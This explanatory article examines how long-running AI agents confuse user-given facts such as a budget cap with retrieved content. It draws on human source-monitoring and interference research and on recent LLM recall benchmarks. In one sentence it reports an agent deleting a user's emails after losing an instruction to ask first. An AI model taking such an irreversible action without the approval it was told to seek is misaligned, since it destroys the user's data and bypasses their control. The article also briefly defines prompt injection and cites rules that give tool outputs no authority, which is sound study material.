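# Keeping User-Supplied Facts Distinct from Retrieved Content in Long-Running AI Agents

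## What does it mean for an agent to keep a user's facts separate from what it retrieves?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls tools, such as a web search or a program that opens emails, and reads what they return until it has finished the task. A job can run for hours and take in hundreds of documents. The user supplies only a few sentences, mostly at the start, that give a budget, a date, a preference, or a rule about what the agent must not do. An agent keeps the user's facts separate if, at any later point, it can still use what the user said, attribute it to the user, and avoid mistaking anything it has read since for something the user said.

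A user-supplied fact is anything the user stated directly, including preferences, decisions and limits on the agent. Retrieved content is text that reaches the agent from searches, files, databases, web pages or other tools. The distinction depends on where the information came from, not on whether it is accurate.

A user asks an agent to handle the renewal of a software contract. In the opening message, the user caps the cost at $48,000 and forbids the agent to sign anything without the user's approval. The agent then reads 200 emails and web pages, including the vendor's offer of $52,000, a rival's price list showing $45,000, and old invoices and newsletters with other prices.

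### How the text reaches the model

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model first builds a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's message. The model then either replies to the user or requests a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without requesting another tool, which can take hundreds of tool calls, according to Bolin.

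At each step, the model can read only its context, which consists of the instructions, the user's messages, the tool outputs and the model's own earlier writing. Codex sends the whole context with every request instead of relying on the server to store the previous one. The model therefore cannot use a fact that has dropped out of the context unless the agent looks it up again. In the contract task, if the documents average 300 words, about 60,000 words separate the user's two limits from the agent's next action.

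Role tags mark who supplied each stretch of this text. OpenAI (2025) published the format for gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download. A special token opens each message, a short header names the role, another token introduces the content and another closes it. The roles are system, developer, user, assistant and tool, and the model should prioritize conflicting instructions in that order. The header of a tool's output includes the tool's name. The software then joins the messages into one string.

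The context has no separate compartments for the user and the vendor. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the model's input as a single stream of tokens (words or pieces of words) divided by tags. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with a database. A database engine treats commands and data as different kinds of thing, and programmers can force it to keep them apart. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can mark part of the text as data or train the model to prioritize instructions, but the underlying technology has no built-in distinction between the two.

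Any separation must then come from the tags, from training the model to treat differently tagged text differently, or from the surrounding software. Software can enforce part of the separation regardless of what the model writes. For example, a program that stores the figure 48,000 in a field can block any order above it. This approach works much less well for a preference such as "I'd rather not deal with a reseller".

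Security researchers worry about the same weakness because of prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text a model will read, such as an email or web page, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user or developer. The contract emails contain no attack, and the errors described below can occur without one.

Messages tagged with the user role can contain text the user didn't write. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), its public rulebook for how its models should behave, defines the user role as input from end users "or a catch-all for data". Codex, according to Bolin, inserts a message under the user role before the user has typed anything, giving the current folder and the type of command line. Under Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, the programmer returns every tool result inside a message whose role is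 "user". A label on the inner block still identifies it as a tool result, but a program that looked only at the role would count the vendor's $52,000 among the user's own words.

### Summaries and saved notes

A model can handle only so many tokens in one call, counting both input and output, and a long task will reach the limit. The usual solution is compaction, which replaces older parts of the context with a shorter summary. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a system that detects when the conversation has passed a set number of tokens, generates a summary, puts it in its own block, and continues from there.

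The model decides what goes into the summary before anyone knows which details will matter. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a 2025 guide for developers, warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose subtle details whose importance only becomes clear later. According to the guide, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, carried forward the summary and the five files it had opened most recently at the time. In the contract example, this method would keep the last five documents in full, but the user's opening message would survive only in the model's paraphrase. Users can't always check that paraphrase. In Codex, part of the compacted history is an encrypted item, so a user cannot open it to see whether the $48,000 is still there.

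A memory store is a record outside the context, such as a file of notes, that the agent can search in later steps or sessions. Anthropic gives the example of Claude playing Pokémon, where the agent kept tallies over thousands of game steps and read its own notes to resume after each context reset. Such notes help the agent retain facts, but they can obscure where those facts came from, because the role tags belong to the conversation and not to the notes. A saved line such as "Budget: $48,000" is text that the model wrote, and when the agent looks it up next month, it may well arrive as the output of a search tool, under the same kind of tag as the vendor's email.

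### Four errors in the contract task

The agent can fail to apply the cap in two ways. Around the 150th document, the software may compact the history into a summary such as "negotiate renewal, compare vendors", which leaves out the figure. Or the figure may still be in the context but have no effect on what the model writes. The two failures look the same from outside, and in either case the agent may accept $52,000. The approval rule can be lost the same way, with worse results, because a signature is harder to take back than a draft. In one reported case, an agent deleted its user's emails because it had lost an instruction to ask first.

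Replacement is harder to notice because the agent still has a cap to work with, though the wrong one. It writes "your limit of $52,000" and recommends an offer $4,000 too high. Or it mistakes the rival's $45,000 for the cap and turns down a $47,000 offer that the user would have accepted, and the user may never hear of it. An agent with no cap might at least ask for one. Psychologists have studied similar confusions in human memory for decades.

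In the other two errors, the user's own facts may be intact, but the agent has added something else to them. Suppose the agent writes "you mentioned a price of $45,000" when the figure came from the rival's price list. The figure may be accurate, but an agent has good reason to check a price from a web page and little reason to check one it attributes to the user, so the misattribution also removes a safeguard.

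A similar problem appeared in 2025 in the assistant of Kagi, a subscription search engine. A user complained on Kagi's feedback forum about replies from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models the assistant offered. After a web search, later replies described the results as something the user was "showing" the assistant. The old snippets also kept affecting answers after the conversation had moved on, as if the user were uploading the same files again with every message. According to the complaint, the problem had gone away once before and come back.

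This is a single complaint about one product, with no count of how often the fault occurred and no evidence of where it lay. If Kagi's software placed the search results inside the user's messages, the model's replies matched the tags, and the true source was lost before the model read anything. In that case, a better model alone could not have met the user's demand that the assistant always know which information came from the person and which came from its own searches.

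The fourth error is a false record in memory. The vendor's email ends by suggesting that a three-year term would make sense for both sides. When the agent summarizes the session for its memory store, it writes "User has decided on a three-year term". The user can object to a wrong attribution in a reply, but seldom looks at memory entries. The next session then starts from the entry without the email that would show where the claim came from.

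### What the agent has to keep

To prevent these errors, the agent, or the software around it, needs to remember more than the figures. For each item, it needs the content, the source, whether the item is still current, and which questions it may be used to decide.

| Content | Source | Current until | What it may settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal costs at most $48,000 | User's opening message | The user changes it | How much the agent may commit |
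| No signature without approval | User's opening message | The user lifts it | Whether the agent may sign |
| Price of $52,000 | Vendor's email | The vendor makes a new offer | What the vendor is asking |
| Price of $45,000 | Rival's price list | The rival updates the page | What the rival advertises |
| Three-year term makes sense | Vendor's email | The vendor drops the idea | What the vendor would like |

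An agent can confuse an outdated fact with a current one even when the user clearly supplied both. Suppose the user raises the cap to $50,000 on the second day. The old figure stays in the context. Codex, for example, prefers to record a settings change by adding a new message rather than editing the earlier one, because editing earlier text would force the system to reprocess the prompt, which takes more compute. Both caps now carry the user's tag, and only their order shows which one holds. Under the Model Spec, a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level of authority, but an agent cannot apply that rule if it is working from a summary that kept both numbers and dropped their order.

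The last column of the table concerns authority, meaning what a source is entitled to settle, which is separate from whether its claims are true. By default, OpenAI gives no authority to tool outputs, the assistant's own earlier messages, or quoted text inside a user's message. The model may use their contents as information but should not follow instructions in them. For tasks with real consequences, the Model Spec also calls for an agreed scope, which covers the goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. In one example, the assistant proposes a total budget of $4,000 for a business trip to London and waits for the user to confirm before booking. The document suggests keeping such terms in a structured record, with fields for the maximum cost and the permitted tools. Only the original user or the developer can widen the scope, even if going beyond it seems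 to be in the user's interest. So if the vendor writes that nothing under $50,000 is available any more, the agent has good reason to ask the user but may not raise the cap itself. OpenAI describes all this as intended behaviour and acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully match it.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, makes a related distinction between what influences a decision and what supports it. A tool output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false memory entry can cause an action without supporting it. In the case of the three-year term, a complete log would show the agent reading the entry and then requesting a three-year quote. That would explain the request, but it would not be evidence that the user wanted one. To find out whether the user did, someone would have to trace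 the entry back to the vendor's email.

The user can still be wrong about some facts. Suppose the opening message also said that the old contract expires on 30 June, but the signed contract, one of the 200 documents, gives 31 May. The user decides the cap, but the signed contract is better evidence of the expiry date, and an agent that kept 30 June because the user said so could miss the deadline. OpenAI's reasons for an agent to ask before taking a step with serious consequences include user mistakes such as a missing "not", contradictory details, or a pasted passage that the user didn't read closely. Pasted text is also a problem for any scheme that relies on tags, because a vendor's email that the user copies into the chat gets the user's tag even though the vendor wrote it.

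An agent that keeps its sources separate can tell the user that they gave 30 June but the signed contract has 31 May, and ask which date to work to. If a summary has already merged the two dates, the agent can't see the conflict and won't know to ask.

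## What does research on human memory say about confusing the sources of facts?

People make mistakes much like the contract agent's. A person can remember a price correctly but be wrong about who quoted it, or give an old phone number long after learning the new one. Source monitoring is psychologists' term for judging where remembered information came from. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out a theory of how people do this and applies it to eyewitness testimony, to fiction that people come to believe as fact, and to cryptomnesia, in which someone mistakes another person's idea for their own.

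### Memories without labels

The theory, which Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia article *Source Monitoring* explains in detail, holds that people rarely store a label for a memory's source. A remembered event comes back as a set of features, such as objects, places, voices, colours, emotions and what the person was thinking at the time. Usually no single feature shows whether the memory came from a dream, a conversation or a newspaper story, so people infer the source by comparing the features with what they expect memories from each source to be like.

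People make most of these inferences quickly and hardly notice doing so. Sometimes they reason more slowly, usually because a mistake would have consequences. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, a person vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, but rejects the memory after recalling that Frank was out of town that day.

The same process produces both accurate and mistaken judgments about where a memory came from, so people cannot eliminate the errors by disabling a separate faulty part. Memories from different sources overlap in their features, and some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. Errors become more common when two sources resemble each other, when attention is divided during the event or the test, when time is short, and when people accept a weak match as good enough. A person would find the figures in the contract task hard to keep apart because they are similar.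 The user's cap, the vendor's offer and the rival's price are all dollar amounts for the same renewal, and only $7,000 separates the lowest from the highest.

### One's own thoughts and what really happened

Johnson and Raye had already described a narrower version of the problem, reality monitoring, in 1981. It means telling what one perceived from what one only thought or imagined, as when people wonder whether they took their medication or only thought about taking it. Memories of real events tend to include more detail of sight, sound, time and place, while memories of imagined events tend to include more traces of the mental work that produced them.

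If people rely on these differences, imagining something in more detail should cause more mistakes. In *Discriminating memories for actual and imagined taste experiences*, blindfolded people tasted four common fruits and imagined the taste of four others, attending to either a few or many of each fruit's sensory qualities. A week later they sorted twelve fruit names into tasted, imagined and new. Those who had attended to a few qualities sorted the tasted and imagined fruits accurately. Those who had attended to many tended to remember tasting the fruits they had only imagined.

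People also make this mistake without trying to imagine anything. Johnson, Bransford and Solomon found in 1973 that people who hear that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor often remember hearing that he broke it. The listener infers the breakage while making sense of the sentence, then attributes it to the speaker. The false record of the three-year term is similar, because the agent's paraphrase adds a decision that no one stated.

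On lists of word pairs, people more often mistake a word they imagined for one they saw than the reverse, according to *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026), which adapted the task for six language models. An agent with the same bias would tend to treat its own guesses as things it had been told.

### Misleading information after the event

The best-known experiments on mixed-up sources concern eyewitnesses. In *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) showed 195 students 30 colour slides of a red Datsun turning a corner and knocking down a pedestrian. Each slide was shown for about three seconds. About half the students saw the car at a stop sign, and the rest saw it at a yield sign. They then answered 20 questions, one of which asked whether another car had passed the Datsun while it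 was at the stop sign or, in the other version, the yield sign. The question mentioned the sign they had seen for 95 students and the other sign for 100. After 20 minutes on an unrelated story, the students looked at pairs of slides and picked the one they had seen before.

Among students whose question named the right sign, 75% chose the correct slide, compared with 41% of those whose question named the wrong sign. Students who had simply forgotten the sign would be guessing, which would give 50%, so the question seems to have pushed some students towards the wrong sign. However, the drop below 50% is small and is significant only on a one-tailed test.

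Some students may have remembered the sign but chosen the other one because they thought the experimenters wanted it. Loftus and colleagues checked this with 90 more students. At the end, a form explained the study's purpose and let students report that the slide had shown one sign and the question had mentioned another. Of the 17 misled students who had picked the wrong slide, only two reported a difference. In a third experiment, with 648 students, the misleading question caused more errors when it came just before the test than when it came right after the slides, while the memory was still fresh.

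The misinformation effect has held up. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of 480 studies with 59,079 participants, puts its average size at about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Warning people after they encounter the misinformation reduces the effect. Results vary so much between studies that the meta-analysis suggests treating the effect as a family of related phenomena.

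Researchers still disagree about what happens to the original memory of a detail when people are misled about it. Loftus and colleagues thought that the suggested detail either replaced the original in memory or became so much stronger that the original was effectively inaccessible. McCloskey and Zaragoza objected in 1985 that people who never noticed the original detail would accept the suggested one because the test offered it. They showed people a hammer, later mentioned a screwdriver, and then left the screwdriver off the test, asking them to choose between a hammer and a wrench. Misled people did as well as those who had not been misled. In 1989, Chandler used the same kind of test with pictures that were harder to tell apart, sections of one lily pond, and did find impaired memory for the originals.

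In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026) ran an online version of the third Loftus experiment. Participants watched a car accident staged in the video game *Grand Theft Auto* and later read statements from supposed fellow witnesses. When participants had four answers to choose from and bet points on their confidence, the misinformation effect shrank but did not disappear, so the wish to please the experimenter explains only part of it. The effect vanished when the misleading material came before the accident. This fits the idea that later information overwrites or blocks the earlier memory, although Wiechert and colleagues caution that the reversed order itself may have produced the result.

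### Asking where a fact came from

In two 1989 experiments, described in Nuest's 1993 master's thesis *And That's the Way It Was?*, Lindsay and Johnson varied the memory question rather than the event. People looked at a picture and then read a text about it. For half of them, the text mentioned objects that were not in the picture. Some people then took a yes/no test on whether each object had been in the picture, while others had to say whether each object came from the picture, the text, both or neither.

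On the yes/no test, people who had read a misleading text said they had seen objects they had only read about. On the source test, they did no worse than people who had read an accurate text. One objection was that the yes/no instructions asked whether an object was "present in the picture", so a person could answer yes because of the text while knowing they had only read about the object. In their second experiment, Lindsay and Johnson asked people what they remembered seeing and removed wording from the source test that might have warned them about the false objects, and the result was the same.

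Participants took those tests soon after seeing the picture. Nuest repeated the second experiment with a week's delay, expecting the source test to fail, but it still prevented the effect. *Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults*, a 1999 study of 128 people, found the same difference between the two tests.

According to source monitoring theory, a yes/no question encourages people to answer from familiarity, and an object they have just read about is familiar. A question about origin makes them look for features that distinguish a picture from a text, which can help only if those features are still in memory. In other experiments, misled people recalled fewer details of the event and sometimes named the wrong source for the details they did recall, so asking about origin cannot correct every error.

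For the contract agent, this suggests asking "Who set a limit, and where?" instead of "Is the limit $52,000?" Experiments are needed to show whether models benefit from this as people do.

### Old and new answers to the same question

Long before the eyewitness studies, psychologists had a simpler way to make one fact interfere with another. In the AB-AC design, people learn a list of word pairs, then a second list that gives each cue word a new partner:

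1. First list (A–B): harbour – pencil
2. Second list (A–C): harbour – tiger
3. "What went with harbour in the first list?" A person who has lost "pencil", or says "tiger", shows retroactive interference.
4. "What went with harbour in the second list?" A person who has lost "tiger", or says "pencil", shows proactive interference.

Retroactive interference occurs when later learning impairs recall of something learned earlier, and proactive interference occurs when earlier learning impairs recall of something learned later. To measure either, experimenters compare people who learned both lists with people who learned only the tested list, because everyone forgets some pairs even without interference. A wrong answer that comes from the other list is called an intrusion. The Datsun experiment has much the same form, but it uses a single cue, the sign at the corner, and a questionnaire supplied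 the second answer.

In the contract task, the agent sees the $48,000 cap before the vendor's $52,000 price. An agent that fails to recall the cap because of the later price shows retroactive interference. If the user raises the cap to $50,000 on the second day and the agent keeps enforcing $48,000, the interference is proactive.

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) adapted the AB-AC design for language models and found proactive interference stronger than retroactive interference in all 39 models they compared. They called this the reverse of the human pattern, but the human pattern is less consistent than that suggests. They acknowledge in their own review of the research that retroactive interference tends to be stronger in people when the test follows immediately, and that extended earlier learning can reverse this.

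Benton Underwood's 1957 paper *Interference and Forgetting* is famous for showing how strongly earlier learning can interfere with recall of newer material, an effect called proactive interference. Underwood gathered published experiments in which people learned a list and tried to recall it a day later. People who had learned no earlier lists in the laboratory forgot about a quarter of it, while those who had learned many forgot about three-quarters. Psychologists had been reusing the same volunteers, and much of the forgetting they measured came from the earlier lists.

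Underwood reported in 1948 that retroactive interference was stronger than proactive interference five hours after learning, but that the two were about equal after 48 hours. The usual explanation is that the answers learned first partly recover with time and start to compete with the newer ones.

The claim that retroactive interference is stronger in people therefore applies to tests given soon after learning, to people with little earlier practice. The classic human experiments also gave each cue two answers, but Chattaraj and Raj gave the models up to 300. Until someone tests people on the same sequences, it is hard to say that models reverse the human pattern.

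### The contract errors beside the human findings

The table compares the four errors in the contract task with these findings. Replacement has two rows because the wrong figure can be newer or older than the right one.

| Error | In the contract task | Closest finding in people |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The agent accepts $52,000 and mentions no cap | Retroactive interference, if later documents crowd out a cap that is still in the context |
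| Replacement by a newer figure | "Your limit of $52,000" | Retroactive interference with an intrusion; the misinformation effect |
| Replacement by an older figure | The agent enforces $48,000 after the user has raised the cap to $50,000 | Proactive interference with an intrusion |
| Wrong attribution | "You mentioned a price of $45,000" | Source monitoring error |
| False record in memory | "User has decided on a three-year term" | Source monitoring error, with an inference added, as with the broken pitcher |

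Some cases fit more than one row. An agent that writes "your limit of $52,000" may have lost the user's $48,000 cap and filled the gap with the most recent price, or it may still have the cap in its context and believe that the user also named $52,000. Lindsay and Johnson's method of asking separately who gave each figure could help distinguish these. If the agent answers that the vendor gave $52,000 and the user $48,000, the sources were available and the agent failed to use them.

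### Where the comparison breaks down

The students in the Datsun experiment could not go back to the slides, but a model can reread the exact text of the user's opening message as long as it is still in the context. Overlooking that message is therefore more like failing to check a document than forgetting it. The human findings on delay also don't carry over directly, because an agent that pauses overnight and resumes with the same context has lost nothing. Instead, the amount of competing text grows between the user's message and the agent's next action.

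A second difference is that a model's context has role tags that label sources, though some of the labels may be wrong. Johnson and colleagues based their theory on the absence of such labels in human memory. But an agent has to guess the source of an entry in its saved notes from the entry's wording and plausibility, much as people do.

Compaction has no close equivalent in human memory. Psychologists still argue over whether misinformation destroys a memory or only blocks access to it, and warnings and questions about sources help people because some of the original memory survives. If a summary leaves out the cap, no cue or question can recover it from the model's context, though the agent can look it up if the surrounding software kept the full history. An investigator can also use that history to find exactly when the cap disappeared, which a psychologist cannot do with a witness's memory.

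A model also draws on its training data, which carries no role tag. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a retrieved document overlaps with that data, a model can produce the same text from either, and the output does not show which it used. If the vendor's standard price appeared on the web before the model's training, the agent might quote it from its training data and credit it to the email it has just read.

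## Can a model still recall the right value after many competing values?

In the contract task, the agent reads the user's cap once and then reads dozens of other prices for the same renewal. Researchers have measured how well language models recall one value among many competing ones, with tests derived from psychology's AB-AC word lists. Some tests measure recall of the latest value, which the agent needs if the user has changed the cap, while others measure recall of the first, which it needs if the cap hasn't changed.

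### Recalling the latest value

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave each model a long stream of key-value pairs in a single message. Each key was a category, such as "visual art" or "tools", and each value was an item from that category, such as "Pollock" or "hammer". Each new value replaced the key's previous one. They shuffled together the pairs for 46 keys, with 3 to 400 values per key. The model then had to state the current value of every key, and its accuracy was the share of the 46 it got right. With 400 values per key, it had to pick 46 pairs out of 18,400.

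The task needs little searching, because the answer is always the last value listed for its key. Accuracy still fell in every model, by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the number of updates doubled. The models, all available by May 2025, ranged from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. Medium-sized and large models both started at 100% accuracy. By 400 updates, all but one of the medium-sized models had fallen to zero, while the large ones still got a fair number right.

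With few updates, wrong answers were usually values from just before the correct one. With more updates, they came from further back. At the heaviest loads, models often gave words that had never appeared in the stream, or one of the first few values for the key.

Such failures might come from the length of the stream, whatever its contents. To check, Wang and Sun kept the stream at a constant length, with 46 keys and either 125 or 350 updates each, and varied only how many keys the model had to report. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time when it had to report two keys, even with more than a hundred competing values per key, but less than 5% of the time when it had to report all 46. Stream length and the number of old values per key stayed constant, so neither alone can explain the difference. An agent checking one cap before it signs is much closer to the two-key test than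 to the 46-key test behind the main results.

Longer values made the task even harder. With 20 updates per key, joining ten words into each value brought every model below 40%. Users often attach conditions to a limit, such as "$48,000 excluding tax, unless support is included", which gives an agent more to get wrong than a bare figure would.

### Telling the model to ignore earlier values

People can deliberately set aside outdated information when told to, so Wang and Sun tested whether models could too. Late in the stream, after most of the old values, they inserted an instruction to forget all previous updates to a given key. At 100 updates, this improved accuracy by less than ten percentage points, and it made GPT-4.1 mini worse. Models' errors also shifted toward values from just before the instruction, as if it had drawn attention to the text it was meant to rule out.

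Asking models to first work out where the answer would be did not help either. They correctly placed it at the end of the stream but were no better at retrieving it. In three of four comparisons, versions of a model that reason at length before answering did no better than the ordinary version. The reasoning versions often reached their output limit, so Wang and Sun could test them only up to about 100 updates.

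Wang and Sun did improve recall with one trick. They inserted a fake exchange 120 updates before the end, in which a user asked for all the current values and an assistant answered with invented ones. A new user message then introduced the remaining updates. With this change, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. A plain sentence announcing a new session had little effect, so the gain probably came from the change of speaker or the appearance of a finished task. The trick would be dangerous for the contract agent because it weakens the influence of everything before the break, including the user's opening message.

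### First value or last value

Chattaraj and Raj tested 39 models on the same kind of stream. Each model read one value for each of 46 categories, followed by 3 to 300 updates per category in shuffled order, and then had to give either the first value or the last. The sequences were identical for both questions, and each model took the test three times.

| Updates per category | First value correct | Last value correct |
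|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 94% |
| 10 | 94% | 68% |
| 50 | 96% | 45% |
| 100 | 73% | 9% |
| 200 | 46% | 8% |
| 300 | 25% | 3% |

These averages combine the published figures for six reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps by default, and 33 other models. Elsewhere, Chattaraj and Raj give slightly different numbers, with 27% for the first value at 300 updates and a fall from 85% to 2% for the last value. The gap between the two questions is wide in both sets of numbers.

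To compare models by a single number, they measured the area under each model's accuracy curve:

score = ∫ A(N) d[log₁₀(N + 1)], from N = 3 to N = 300

Here A(N) is the percentage of correct answers after N updates. Only six values of N were tested, so in practice the score is calculated by multiplying the average accuracy of each pair of neighbouring levels by the distance between them on the logarithmic scale, then adding the results. The logarithm makes the step from 3 to 30 updates count about as much as the step from 30 to 300. A model that never made a mistake would score 100 × (log₁₀ 301 − log₁₀ 4), or about 188.

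First-value scores averaged 69.5 points higher than last-value scores. The two scores correlated at only 0.21, so one accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. Model size accounted for 49% of the variation in first-value scores but only 6% in last-value scores, and that 6% is indistinguishable from chance. A model's maximum context length made no difference to its first-value score.

Chattaraj and Raj suggest that small models store many items in overlapping form, so later values blur the first one. They suggest that recalling the last value depends instead on where the model directs its attention, which extra parameters don't improve. They did not test this explanation. Their model sizes are also partly guesses, since companies rarely publish them, and they list GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano all at 2.5 trillion parameters. Wang and Sun found that larger models resisted old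 values better, and their evidence on this point is more reliable because they used only models of known size for this question.

### The wrong answers

Chattaraj and Raj classified 5,409 wrong answers about first values and 9,753 about last values. When asked for the last value, models gave a different value from the right category in 56% of errors and no value in 43%. When asked for the first, those shares were 46% and 51%. Invented values made up under 1% of errors for both questions. This conflicts with Wang and Sun's finding that models invented values at heavy loads, though the two studies may have classified doubtful answers differently.

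For the contract agent, intrusions are the more troubling errors because a wrong cap taken from the context looks just like a real one. Responses seldom expressed uncertainty. Only 8.6% of the responses that gave no last value explicitly stated that the model could not tell, and none of those that gave no first value did.

The studies differ on which old value a model is likely to return by mistake. In Chattaraj and Raj's test, wrong answers about the last value came mostly from early in the stream, and 14% were the first value. Wang and Sun also found mostly early values among the errors at heavy loads, but at light loads the errors came from just before the correct value. In a later study, described below, models never returned the first value in the conditions the researchers checked, and they returned the most recent old value far more often than chance.

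### o1 and Claude Opus 4.5

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 recalled first values almost perfectly at every number of updates, scoring 186.4. On last values it scored 22.0, with every answer right at 3 updates and none right from 10 updates on. Claude Opus 4.5, tested with its optional reasoning switched off, scored 178.4 on first values and 170.3 on last values. At 300 updates it still gave the correct last value 72% of the time, while the four models ranked next on last values were all below 10%. All six reasoning models had fallen to 0% accuracy on last values by 50 updates.

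The prompt may explain part of this complete collapse. Chattaraj and Raj print an opening instruction that the model will have to recall the initial values, and they describe the prompt for the last value as the same except for the final question. If that instruction stayed in, the model received conflicting instructions. This cannot fully explain the failure, though, because in one printed example o1 confidently returned the 176th of 300 values, which was neither the first nor the last.

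The averages are safer to use than the figures for single models. GPT-5's first-value score equals o1's, although GPT-5's accuracy at 300 updates was only 38%. The logarithmic scale explains much of this, because the stretch from 200 to 300 updates makes up only 9% of it. But applying the formula to GPT-5's published accuracies gives about 181 instead of the listed 186.4, and for o3-mini it gives about 160 instead of 183.3. One small Llama model supposedly recalled no first values after 3 updates and 76% of them after 300. A summary of the ten best and worst models includes five that do not appear in the full list of 39. The last-value scores of o1 and Claude Opus 4.5 do match their published accuracies, so the contrast between those two models is still supported.

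### Newer models

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, separated the effect of old values from other causes of failure more cleanly. They built conversations of 384 exchanges about everyday records, such as meeting rooms and pickup lockers. One record received up to 256 old identifiers before its current one, and a later message mentioned an old identifier again but called it obsolete. The model had to give the record's current identifier. One control replaced the old identifiers with neutral text, and another applied the same updates to a different record.

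| Model | Correct after 256 old values | Gave an old value | Correct with neutral text | Correct when another record changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 of 36 | 32 | 36 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 of 36 | 2 | 35 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 36 of 36 | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 of 36 | 0 | 36 | 36 |

GPT-4o answered every control question correctly, so it could handle the length of the conversation and the other identifiers. It failed only when the old values belonged to the record in question. The three newer models had thousands of tokens for reasoning, while GPT-4o could write one sentence before its answer, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the extra reasoning. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors at a load where most of Chattaraj and Raj's models failed. However, Guo and colleagues asked about one record at a time, while the earlier studies asked for 46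 values at once.

Newer models still fail when they have to work out the current value. Guo and colleagues gave them logs of 2,048 operations that moved parcels among 16 slots, with some operations cancelled or carried out only in a test area. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly named the parcel in a given slot for 9 of 40 logs. Claude Opus 4.8 did so for 18 of 40 and reached the output limit before answering on nine others. Both models were right in all 40 cases when given the final slot contents directly.

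This is more like making a slip in a long calculation than forgetting a value. In one failure, Claude Opus 4.8 traced a parcel correctly through 210 moves and then misread a single step. The contract agent would face the same difficulty if it had to work out how much of the $48,000 remained after a long series of payments, refunds and cancelled orders.

The problem is less severe in tests on ordinary conversations. In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) asked models about facts that changed during long chats. GPT-5.4 answered 92% correctly with the entire history in its context, and accuracy levelled off near that figure across models of different sizes. Accuracy dropped to 77% when the agent had to rely on a limited memory that it maintained itself.

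*Compress and Forget* (2026) reports that quantization, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory, increases interference from old values. A test of the full-precision model may therefore overstate how well a quantized copy keeps track of changed values.

### Why models return old values

To produce each word, a model gives every earlier position in its context a weight, called attention, and positions with more weight have more influence on the result. The weights always add up to one, so old values and the current value compete for the same total. Guo and colleagues work this out for a simplified model that copies each value with a probability equal to its attention weight. Suppose there are k old values with equal scores, and the current value's score is higher by Δ. Then:

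P(current value) = 1 / (1 + k × e^(−Δ))

With Δ = 3, the model gives the current value about 20 times the weight of any single old one. It answers correctly 95% of the time with one old value, 50% with 20 and 9% with 200. Accuracy falls only because there are more old values. The formula gives an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of k, nearly straight in the middle and much like the decline that Wang and Sun measured. Real models have many layers and can learn to increase Δ as the number of old values grows, which may be why some of them no longer fail.

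The formula implies that a model can return the wrong value while the right one is still available to it. Guo and colleagues found evidence of this inside two open models. They trained a simple classifier to read the current value from the model's internal state as it answered. When the models gave an old value, the classifier still assigned the current one an average probability of 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. When they scrambled the labels, the probability fell to between 3% and 6%. Psychologists have no comparable way to check whether a misled witness still has the original memory.

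The evidence on attention is less consistent. In Qwen, the share of attention on old values was 19 percentage points higher when the model failed than when it succeeded. In Llama, the difference was about one point, too small to distinguish from zero.

Guo and colleagues then changed the models' attention directly, increasing the weight on the current value and reducing it on the old ones. Accuracy rose from 42% to 89% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 5% to 81% in Mistral-7B, and nearly all the answers that had been right stayed right. The result supports the explanation, but the method is hard to use as a fix because a separate program must first identify the current value, and the user needs access to the model's internals, which companies with closed models don't offer.

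### Training the weakness away

In *Learning to Forget*, Xie (2026) tried to build the correction into the model. The method, SleepGate, adds a component that compares entries in the model's record of its context and marks an earlier one as replaced when a later one is similar enough. A small network then scores each entry from 0 to 1 for how much of it to keep, and the model adds five times the natural logarithm of that score to the entry's attention score. A score of 0.01 therefore lowers the attention score by about 23 points, which leaves the entry with almost no weight. Xie first trained the network to recognize replaced entries, then trained the whole system together on streams that grew from 5 updates to 30.

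The test of SleepGate, a method for managing a model's context, used a tiny model with 793,000 parameters and artificial symbols instead of words. With SleepGate, the model recalled the latest value 99.5% of the time after 5 updates, 97% after 10, 73.5% after 15 and 16.5% after 30. After 30 updates, 62% of its answers were old values. Accuracy never exceeded 18% with any of the five other methods, including leaving the context unchanged.

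That comparison overstates SleepGate's advantage. The unchanged model was right only 8% of the time even when the stream held a single value, so it had apparently not learned the task at all. SleepGate's failure at 30 updates is more informative, because it had been trained with that many. Xie acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that the method works in a large model or on ordinary language.

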